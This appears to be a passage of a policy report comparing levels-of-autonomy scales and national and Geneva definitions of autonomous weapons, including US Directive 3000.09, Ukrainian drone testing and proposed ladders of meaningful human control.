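For a weapon, the environmental axis is the most useful addition. Software that can find a lone tank in a desert may fail in a town full of lorries and buses, even though the operator's part in the attack is the same. But the three scores, like the levels of the four stages, must be weighted before they can be combined into a single ranking. The levels were also hard to tell apart in practice. Baker and Phillips note that NIST's graphic does not distinguish between levels 1 and 2, between 4 and 5, or among 7, 8 and 9.

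ALFUS and Clough's scale both grade what a machine can do without help, whereas a PACT contract records what a pilot allows it to do. A drone that can complete an attack alone would keep its high grade on ALFUS and Clough's scale even if its commander ordered it to ask permission before firing.

### Levels in American plans

The US Air Force's long-range plans used "level" more in the cockpit designers' sense, as a setting that an operator adjusts rather than a grade that a vehicle attains. Under its 2009 to 2047 plan for uncrewed aircraft, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, people would "retain the ability to change the level of autonomy" to suit the type or phase of a mission. An Air Force vision document goes further and describes control of tasks, subsystems and even entire vehicles passing back and forth between people and machines. Some functions would be manual, some would come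 with recommendations, and others would run under a supervisor on the loop.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, rejected levels of autonomy in 2012, but proposals for new ones continued. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, argued that the Air Force needed a shared framework and suggested levels from 1 to 5 for the autonomous features of its drones. It sorted these functions into three groups. Core functions fly and navigate the aircraft, mission functions include managing sensors and releasing weapons, and teaming functions let it work with other aircraft. This grouping separates flying from releasing weapons, but it still puts weapon release in the same group as sensor management.

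### Drones in 2025 and 2026

Research for the US military still uses numbered levels. In 2025, Baker and Phillips, whose work the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, proposed six levels for satellites. At level 3, a satellite handles its own faults without approval but submits its mission plans to ground controllers. At level 4, it carries out those plans and reports the results. Baker and Phillips think the levels are useful for education and for communicating with lawmakers, officials and the public, a more modest purpose than specifying a design. Their scale ranks satellites rather than weapons, and it leaves out complexity for now.

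Ukraine, which is developing armed drones during a war, describes them by their performance in tests rather than by level of automation. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports on tests in September 2026 with Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. A buyer can check a requirement such as the 500 metres on a test range, but not a rating such as "level 4". The ministry says that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance has grown tenfold since the start of the year and that a human still decides on each strike.

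The ministry's *Next-generation interceptors* describes Ukraine's interceptor drones, which hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones, in similar terms. The operator tracks targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The system then guides the interceptor towards the target, identifies the enemy drone, tracks it and attacks. So some of the identification happens after the operator's approval, as it does with the fighter pilot's homing missile.

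The Odessa Journal quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, as saying that up to 95 per cent of these interceptors' engagement cycle, from launch to the destruction of the target, is automated. He does not appear to have explained what the percentage measures. If the cycle starts at launch, the figure may leave out the operator's choice of target. If it includes that choice, the most consequential human decision is part of the remaining 5 per cent.

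The ministry has an official scale with numbered levels, but it applies to UAV operators rather than the aircraft. *The Basic Qualification Levels for UAV operators have been finalized* sets out four levels. The lowest covers flying micro and mini drones within sight at up to 900 metres above the ground.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that autonomy is not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. It uses a US military definition, which requires a system to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. The ministry calls its interceptors autonomous because they complete certain functions on their own after a person gives a command, so the same drone can be autonomous in the ministry's sense but not under the US military definition.

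None of these Ukrainian announcements ranks a weapon by a numbered level of autonomy. But announcements are not technical specifications, and Ukraine's procurement staff may use an unpublished scale. It is unclear whether weapon programmes elsewhere still used numbered scales in 2025 and 2026, because the recent one from US military research is for satellites and the Mitchell Institute's was only a proposal.

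## Where do doctrine and diplomacy draw the line for autonomous weapons?

A Ukrainian interceptor drone can be autonomous as its own ministry uses the term but not under an American military definition. Such disagreements are common because most governments define autonomous weapons by a threshold, and they set it in different places. The automation scales instead treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and no single step need have special consequences. A law that bans some weapons, or a policy that sends them to a special review, needs a threshold so that officials know which weapons it covers. An engineer deciding how much to automate usually finds a scale more useful.

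Many people describe autonomy as both a spectrum and a set of categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as a spectrum that depends on how much control an operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target, then gives the three categories into which the Pentagon divides it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey divided human control into five levels.

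### The American directive

The United States issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive has three categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** can do the same, but an operator monitors it and can step in to stop an engagement.
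- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The main line runs between semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which include operator-supervised weapons. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, it falls roughly between level 5 (consent), where the machine acts only if the operator approves, and level 6 (exception), where it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. The hypothetical aircraft that needs its operator's approval to attack a radar truck is therefore semi-autonomous. If it instead gives the operator 20 seconds to veto the attack, it is most naturally classed as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

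The threshold reflects a change that was hidden by averaging the aircraft's four levels, but it does not cover the other stages. A weapon is semi-autonomous whether its operator searches for the truck with her own camera or has two seconds to approve the software's suggestion.

A weapon's category determines who must approve it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of the directive, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before they enter service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. If engineers later change an approved weapon substantially, for example by giving it new kinds of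 targets or a new environment, it may need both reviews again.

Several kinds of weapon can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
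- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

The defensive weapons qualify only if they engage objects, not people. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines, even though the landmine is perhaps the oldest weapon that attacks without anyone choosing the victim.

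The review treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Suppose the hypothetical aircraft uses adaptive automation, so that it normally waits for its operator's approval but starts countdowns when the operator is overloaded. It needs senior approval even if it spends nearly all its time waiting, because the exemptions for defence do not cover hunting for radar trucks.

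The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* kept most of the original 2012 policy. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing technology site, called it "a clarification, not a major change". The 2012 version covered guided munitions that could "independently select and discriminate targets", and the 2023 version covers those "capable of automated target selection".

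The directive does not ban any category of weapon, and nothing in its text would stop the senior officials from approving an offensive, fully autonomous one. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons. It is aware of no reports to the contrary, but adds that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying them.

### How much judgment is appropriate?

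Weapons of every category must be designed to leave their commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not refer to a scale, and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision of the policy again left it unexplained. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates.

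A flexible standard makes some sense, because a ship's gun facing a dozen missiles and a drone looking for one vehicle in a busy town need different arrangements for human control. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the gun useless. But an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails the standard.

The standard does not require constant control. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, people can exercise some of the judgment before launch by setting limits on area and time. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator.

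The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The messages in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, for example, only hinted at the difference. A tester could check a requirement like this with a group of trained operators, but has no way to check "appropriate".

### A formation that scatters

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by what an operator has selected. If she selects one truck, the distinction is fairly clear. But she may also select a "specific target group", which the directive describes as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. The word "particular" suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, though the directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define the group.

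Just Security illustrates the difficulty with a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a tank formation. Reconnaissance aircraft spotted the tanks 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A drone searching this area may find a tank of the right type but be unable to tell whether it belonged to the original formation. In practice, the drone is searching for a class of vehicle rather than the particular group its operator selected.

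A weapon's classification can also depend on whether it is judged by its capability or by the policy governing its use. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said that an operator must decide whether to engage each potential target. Just Security concludes that a weapon capable of working autonomously is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one.

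Outsiders usually cannot tell which setting was in use. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, being used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputed this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

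### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The secretary must then review the directive every year to keep up with changes in AI.

The memorandum gives little idea of what should change. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable and controllable, but also for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention the three categories or the senior review. In a letter published a week later (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), US Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and harm to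 civilians in countries that host American forces. He warned that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an accident because the United States could lose access to a base as a result.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the definitions, the senior review or the standard of human judgment have changed, and the 2023 version remains the best evidence of American policy.

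While the update was pending, Just Security had suggested defining target groups more closely, with guidance on cases like the scattered tanks, and covering AI agents that sort incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander. Such software can determine which targets a person considers, even though it isn't a weapon and may never release one. A definition that applies only once someone activates a weapon does not cover it.

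### A new chapter on targeting

The US military's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how all the services choose what to attack, is separate from the directive. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in June in a report that NDTV also carried. The only public edition dates from 2018.

According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

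The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and attributed them to several years of work that drew on exercises and wargames.

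A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter a possible future. It is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which can fire without operator input. The official might not count the gun's older software as AI, or a defensive burst as a critical operational decision, but the assurance is difficult to test without definitions of those terms.

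### Britain, France, China and NATO

Other governments have put the threshold much higher. A British doctrine note of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand "higher-level intent" and direction. Such a system would know its commander's aim, perceive its surroundings and choose its own course of action. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored list cannot understand intent, so it counted only as automated under this definition. Britain could therefore state that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as clearly out of step with those of most other governments.

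The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This shifted the focus of British policy from what the machine understands to what people do, and brought it much closer to covering weapons that already exist. But "context-appropriate" is about as open-ended as the American "appropriate levels".

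France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that could change their own rules of operation beyond the limits their commanders had set, and act without any human assessment of the situation. It accepts partially autonomous ones, in which a machine may perform some critical functions within a framework that commanders control. Many weapons that the American directive classes as autonomous would be partially autonomous under French policy.

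China proposed the most demanding definition in a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva. It listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
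- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, adding an off switch removes it from the category. An army would probably not want a weapon that meets the whole list, and one with indiscriminate effects would already be unlawful. A government could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it planned to build. In 2022 China applied a similar list to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which left room for a second group that it considered acceptable.

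NATO's terminology defines autonomy in general terms. Roughly, an autonomous system pursues set goals within programmed limits and without outside intervention, using existing knowledge and new information about its situation. This definition applies to supply trucks as well as missiles. It is useful when allies write joint plans, but it does not distinguish target selection from route selection.

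### The Geneva characterization

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems worked on elements of a possible "instrument", a deliberately neutral word for anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The experts call their description of the weapons a "characterization" to avoid promising a legal definition.

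The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows where the draft stood nine months before the end. It described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three clauses followed:

- A system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.
- A system still counts if someone can use it without causing death, for example to damage an object.
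- States may later modify the characterization or exclude certain types of system.

Without the clause on parameters, a government could argue that a commander who programs a munition to attack "enemy radars" has already selected the target, so the munition only carries out her choice. That argument would exempt almost any weapon with a target profile.

The clause on death resolved a dispute over the word "lethal" in the group's title. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The chair kept the word but added text so that it would not exclude weapons that only destroy equipment.

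The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that evening the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the characterization, by then paragraph 25. An automatic United Nations transcript of his remarks shows two important differences from the December draft, assuming delegates did not change the paragraph again in the few hours before they adopted the report.

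One difference is that "is capable of" replaced "can". The two mean much the same in ordinary English, but the chair stressed that the new phrase applies to the whole description. A system's design purpose and main function are irrelevant, and the group did not adopt wording based on them that some delegations had proposed. A drone that is capable of attacking without approval therefore fits the description even if its owner always keeps a person in the loop. Under the American directive, by contrast, a weapon can skip the senior review if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

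Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone with its autonomous attack function locked but can unlock it with a software update. The chair's remarks leave open whether this drone "is capable of" attacking alone. The answer depends on whether one judges the hardware or the currently installed software.

The other difference is that December's single sentence on target parameters has become two. The first keeps the earlier principle that a weapon is not excluded from the characterization just because a person has specified a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second refers to a "specific group of targets" and evidently excludes weapons that attack only targets people have chosen. The chair explained that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a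 class of objects and the system finds the individual targets, the system still falls within the characterization.

This exception, which the December draft lacked, brings the Geneva text close to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, with a clearer boundary. "Any armoured vehicle" is a class, so a drone that searches for one falls within the characterization. The formation that scatters is still a hard case, because people identified those tanks but the drones may no longer be able to identify them.

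The chair's explanation is a recorded understanding, which carries less weight than the text itself. At the same meeting, Türkiye recorded its own reading that the characterization is descriptive and that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. The following week, in preparatory talks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still regarded the agreed elements as a solid basis for negotiations. Britain, China and Russia all welcomed the report, which also contains measures on human judgment and control.

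The experts asked the convention's Review Conference to endorse their work and decide what should follow. Anews reports that in November 2026 the conference gave them two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty there.

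### Three weapons under six definitions

Three generic weapons show how much these definitions differ. A pilot fires a homing missile at an aircraft she has chosen. A loitering munition searches for radars to attack and has no radio link after launch. A close-in gun defends a ship against missiles in automatic mode while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

| Definition | Homing missile | Loitering munition | Close-in gun |
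|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous; needs senior approval | Operator-supervised autonomous; exempt from senior approval |
| Britain, 2011 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Britain, 2022 | Probably acceptable | Depends on the limits set before launch | Probably acceptable |
| France | Partial autonomy at most | Partial autonomy | Partial autonomy |
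| China, 2018 | Has two of the five characteristics at most | Has three at most | Has two at most |
| Geneva, 2026 | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |

The table applies the definitions to invented weapons, and a government lawyer might dispute several of the results. NATO's general description is left out because it sets no threshold for weapons.

The definitions disagree most about the loitering munition. It selects its own target and nobody can stop it, so it is autonomous under the US definition and falls within the Geneva characterization. It has three of China's five characteristics, since it can kill, works alone after launch and cannot be recalled. It lacks the other two because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Under the 2011 British definition, it would be no more autonomous than the missile.

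The gun meets the Geneva characterization even though few governments object to it. States can address this later because they remain free to revise the characterization, and the December draft expressly mentioned excluding certain types of system. The United States solves the same problem by calling the gun autonomous but exempting it from the senior review. Britain's 2011 definition avoided the problem, but it treated the gun and the loitering munition alike.

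The classification of homing missiles is the least secure. The American directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the launch tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. If a pilot fires the same missile into empty sky in the hope that it will find something, the missile selects the target itself. In the Geneva characterization, the phrase "is capable of" would on its own cover nearly every homing missile, because each could be fired that way. The exception for targets that people have chosen can exclude a missile, but whether it applies depends on how the missile is used. The chair's instruction to read the characterization's two sentences together does not show whether the capability test or the use-based exception prevails when they conflict.

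An aircraft with adaptive automation would raise the same conflict in the middle of a mission. While it waits for approval, it attacks only targets its operator has chosen. When her workload rises and it switches to a countdown, it can also attack targets she hasn't chosen. The American directive requires senior review of any weapon with both modes before it enters service. Under the Geneva approach, the aircraft would count as capable of attacking on its own from takeoff, and the exception for chosen targets might apply to one truck and not to the next.

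## Can a ladder of human control serve as a rule for weapons?

A ladder of human control ranks the ways a person can take part in an attack, whereas government definitions sort weapons into categories. A treaty could use such a ladder to forbid attacks in which the person does too little. The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini turned Noel Sharkey's five-level ladder into a set of conditional rules.

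### Sharkey's five levels

*Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) replaced the labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with levels of supervisory control. He argued that levels make it clearer how command works and who is responsible. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group separate from the Red Cross committee (ICRC). His 2018 *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* presented the levels to diplomats in Geneva, with a verdict on each.

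The guidelines adapt their levels from research on supervisory control but do not match them with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The matches in the third column below are inferred from the wording. Sharkey numbers the levels from the most human control to the least.

| Level | What happens | Nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
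| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | 4 and 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 can be merged with little loss, because they differ only in how the system reports its actions to the operator, which doesn't matter to the people the weapon has hit. Merging levels 4 and 5 loses more, because it gives an operator who must fire the weapon herself the same level as one whose weapon fires as soon as she presses "approve".

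Sharkey considers human control acceptable at levels 1 and 2 of his scale, but not at level 3 or above. The American directive's main dividing line falls roughly between his levels 3 and 4. The hypothetical aircraft that waits for approval before attacking a radar truck therefore doesn't need the Pentagon's senior review, but Sharkey would reject it.

### The psychology behind the lines

Sharkey distinguishes automatic from deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slower and takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it if they have attention to spare.

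At level 1, a commander knows the target area and can notice what has changed since she planned the attack. At level 2, she starts from the software's list, and her automatic reasoning tends to ignore missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter until a wider view shows him shooting at a wolf among his goats. A list of armed men would include him and leave out the wolf. Level 2 is therefore acceptable only if she has the time and quiet to ask whether any target on the list is lawful. A ranked list is riskier because she may just take the top entry.

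At level 3 the operator receives a single suggestion. People tend to believe a suggestion and then look for evidence that confirms it. They are also prone to automation bias, which means accepting the machine's answer without adequate checking. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

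Level 4 adds time pressure, because the operator has only a few seconds to veto an attack. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and invents causes to connect scraps of information, so an operator may mistake people loading muck rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, and have no time to consider the harmless explanation. Sharkey also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone objects undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. His example of a fast veto going wrong is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. The Patriot had also mistaken friendly aircraft for targets, so it is unclear from these accidents how much the short veto time was to blame.

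Level 5 has no operator whose reasoning could fail. Sharkey rejects it because the machine both selects the target and applies the force.

The guidelines end with five conditions for meaningful control. The operator should know the target area, be able to react to changes there, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. These conditions don't correspond exactly to the levels. An operator with ten minutes and her own video feed might meet all five at level 3, while a hurried one might not meet them all at level 2. Rejecting level 3 outright makes sense only if automation bias persists when operators have plenty of time, and a single experiment is weak evidence for that.

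### Rules with an "if" and a "then"

A rule that banned everything below level 2 would also ban the Phalanx gun, which few governments object to. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini look for a rule that still uses levels but doesn't ban the Phalanx.

They start from what human control is for. It should stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the circumstances, which the "if" part of each rule describes under three headings:

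- **What the mission is:** whether it is defensive or offensive, whether people chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people, occupied vehicles or unoccupied objects.
- **Where it takes place:** how quickly the surroundings change, and whether civilians or friendly forces are present.
- **How the weapon does its task:** whether it loiters, learns or works in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

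The "then" part sets the required level. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and a state may go further down the ladder only under an internationally agreed exception.

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's first three levels and change the other two slightly. Their level 4 has a supervisor who can override the weapon's choices and abort the attack, but it doesn't mention limited time. This omission makes level 4 sound safer, although a missile approaching a ship limits the supervisor's time under either wording. Their level 5 adds that the weapon works from mission goals people set beforehand. They still consider it incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets.

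### A gun at sea and a munition over a town

The previous section's close-in gun, which a sailor supervises, is purely defensive. It protects a crewed ship at sea from incoming missiles with nobody aboard, and it does not loiter or learn. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 for this gun, provided that states agree to the exception and the sailor can stop the gun. They name Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as candidates when used to defend against incoming shells and rockets.

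If the crew turned the same gun on small boats, this exception would probably not apply, because the boats carry people. Amoroso and Tamburrini require at least level 3 for attacks on people or occupied vehicles, even on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians nearby. At level 3, someone has to approve each attack and can check whether the people in the boat are surrendering or wounded.

The sailor's supervision is the weak point of the level 4 exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defences must respond faster than a person can follow. They suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. This might help the sailor notice that something is wrong, but perhaps not before the gun fires.

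Suppose a loitering munition searches for enemy radars over a town. The mission is offensive, nobody has chosen a particular radar, there are civilians below, and the munition may circle for hours. None of the exceptions fits, so the default applies and a person must choose the individual radar. A munition without a radio link after launch cannot meet that requirement, so the rule would forbid its use over the town.

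The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach would place human control in the commander's planning before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the conditions that justified the launch may change while the munition circles, for example if a truck-mounted radar parks beside a school.

The aircraft searching for a radar truck falls between these cases. It works at level 3, which an exception might allow in an empty desert. Near a village, the default would require level 2, so the software would have to show the operator both candidates and let her choose. A small change to the display would satisfy that rule, but it would give her hardly any more choice if the second candidate is obviously a tractor.

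The aircraft also could not switch to a countdown in response to operator overload. That would move it from level 3 to level 4, and the "if" part does not consider the operator's workload.

The same missile, such as the British Brimstone, can also have different levels in different attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 if a pilot fires a salvo at a specific line of tanks and the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. If a missile searches a "kill box" for whatever is there, they find no link between the operator's decision and the target. An early Brimstone could only search this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that lets a person pick the target with a laser.

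### Borrowing the levels from cars

Road vehicles already have a widely used set of levels. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), from an American engineering body, defines six according to who does the driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. At least one commentator has sketched a version for weapons. A rough translation might look like this:

| SAE level | On the road | In a weapon |
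|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving | The operator finds the target, aims and fires |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The weapon helps with one task, such as following the target |
| 2 | The system does both while the driver watches the road | The weapon flies and aims while the operator watches the target area |
| 3 | The system drives within set limits and a person takes over on request | The weapon attacks within set limits and the operator takes over on request |
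| 4 | The system drives within set limits and can bring itself to a safe stop | The weapon attacks within set limits and can break off by itself |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a typical driver could | The weapon attacks wherever a trained soldier could |

The most useful idea to borrow from SAE is that a level means little without the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, while a level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "where" heading serves a similar purpose.

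Other parts of the standard transfer badly to weapons. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the SAE levels to organisations' computer systems, warns that the conversion is not mechanical. It needed equivalents for the car's operating conditions and its safe stop, and it replaces the safe stop with the rollback of a computer system to a stable state. An attacking drone might break off and fly home, but a ship's gun that stops firing during a missile attack leaves the ship in danger.

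SAE's driving task also excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel. For a weapon, the closest equivalents are choosing the target and deciding whether to attack it, which Sharkey's levels cover. Two drones could have the same SAE-style level even if a person chose the target for one and software chose it for the other.

### Why SAE avoided "control"

J3016, SAE's standard for driving automation, deliberately avoids saying that a driver or a system "has control", because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. It specifies what the driver and the system each do instead. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) applies this concern about the word to weapons. An engineer may take "control" to mean a loop of sensors and motors, while a lawyer may take it to mean authority over an agent.

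Smith points out that control can mean commanding something or only restraining it, and that a machine can restrain a person. For example, a bomblet might deactivate itself if it lands near a hospital, whatever the pilot wanted. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, could count as a machine that starts its own attacks, or as one that excludes everything except radars from an attack its operator has already started. Sharkey's levels describe how much a person can restrain a machine, so they don't cover a weapon that refuses an unlawful order.

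### A minimum for lawyers

A ladder gives lawyers from different countries a shared vocabulary and a way to state a minimum. "At least level 2 in populated areas" is a more definite rule than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Amoroso and Tamburrini's default also puts the burden on the state that wants less human control, because any use not covered by an exception must stay at level 1 or 2.

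A rule that sets a minimum level of human control needs levels ranked from better to worse. Sharkey's levels are ranked this way, if one accepts the psychology behind them. SAE says that the numbers of its driving automation levels imply no ranking by merit, and it calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". Legislators have used them anyway, and Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* quotes SAE's committee as saying that the industry looks to the levels for citation in laws and regulations. A treaty that copied SAE's levels would also have to specify an edition, because the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed for revision.

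### Evidence for an inspector

An inspector who examines a parked drone may not be able to tell how its operators use it. SAE describes a similar problem with cars, saying that no complete set of tests can verify a system's level and that the level expresses what the manufacturer intended. A level 3 car is still level 3 if the person who should be ready to take over falls asleep. By the same logic, a weapon would keep its level even if its operator approved every target without looking, which would defeat the purpose of a rule about human control.

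Records of actual attacks would be better evidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up a proposal that states should keep a record of each engagement and hand it to a treaty organisation if there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. Such a record could show how many targets the software offered, when the operator responded and whether the weapon fired first. These details would be enough to distinguish level 2 from level 3, and level 3 from level 4, provided nobody had altered the record.

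Deliberation is harder to prove. If the operator approved a target four seconds after it appeared, she can hardly have thought about it much. If she took four minutes, she may have been deliberating or dealing with another drone. An inspector would also need to know what was on her screen and what other work she had at the time.

Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 working paper for ICRAC notes that compliance measures for arms agreements range from states watching one another to international bodies with technical inspectors. States regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, although neither ban has any compliance measures. But a dumdum bullet leaves physical evidence, while a drone strike can look the same whether or not anyone approved it.

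### The charge of rigidity

The United States said at the Geneva talks in 2018 that no single level of human judgment suits every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, and offer their conditional rules as a solution. They hope that negotiable exceptions will win over governments that fear losing their missile defences. States would tell one another which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why.

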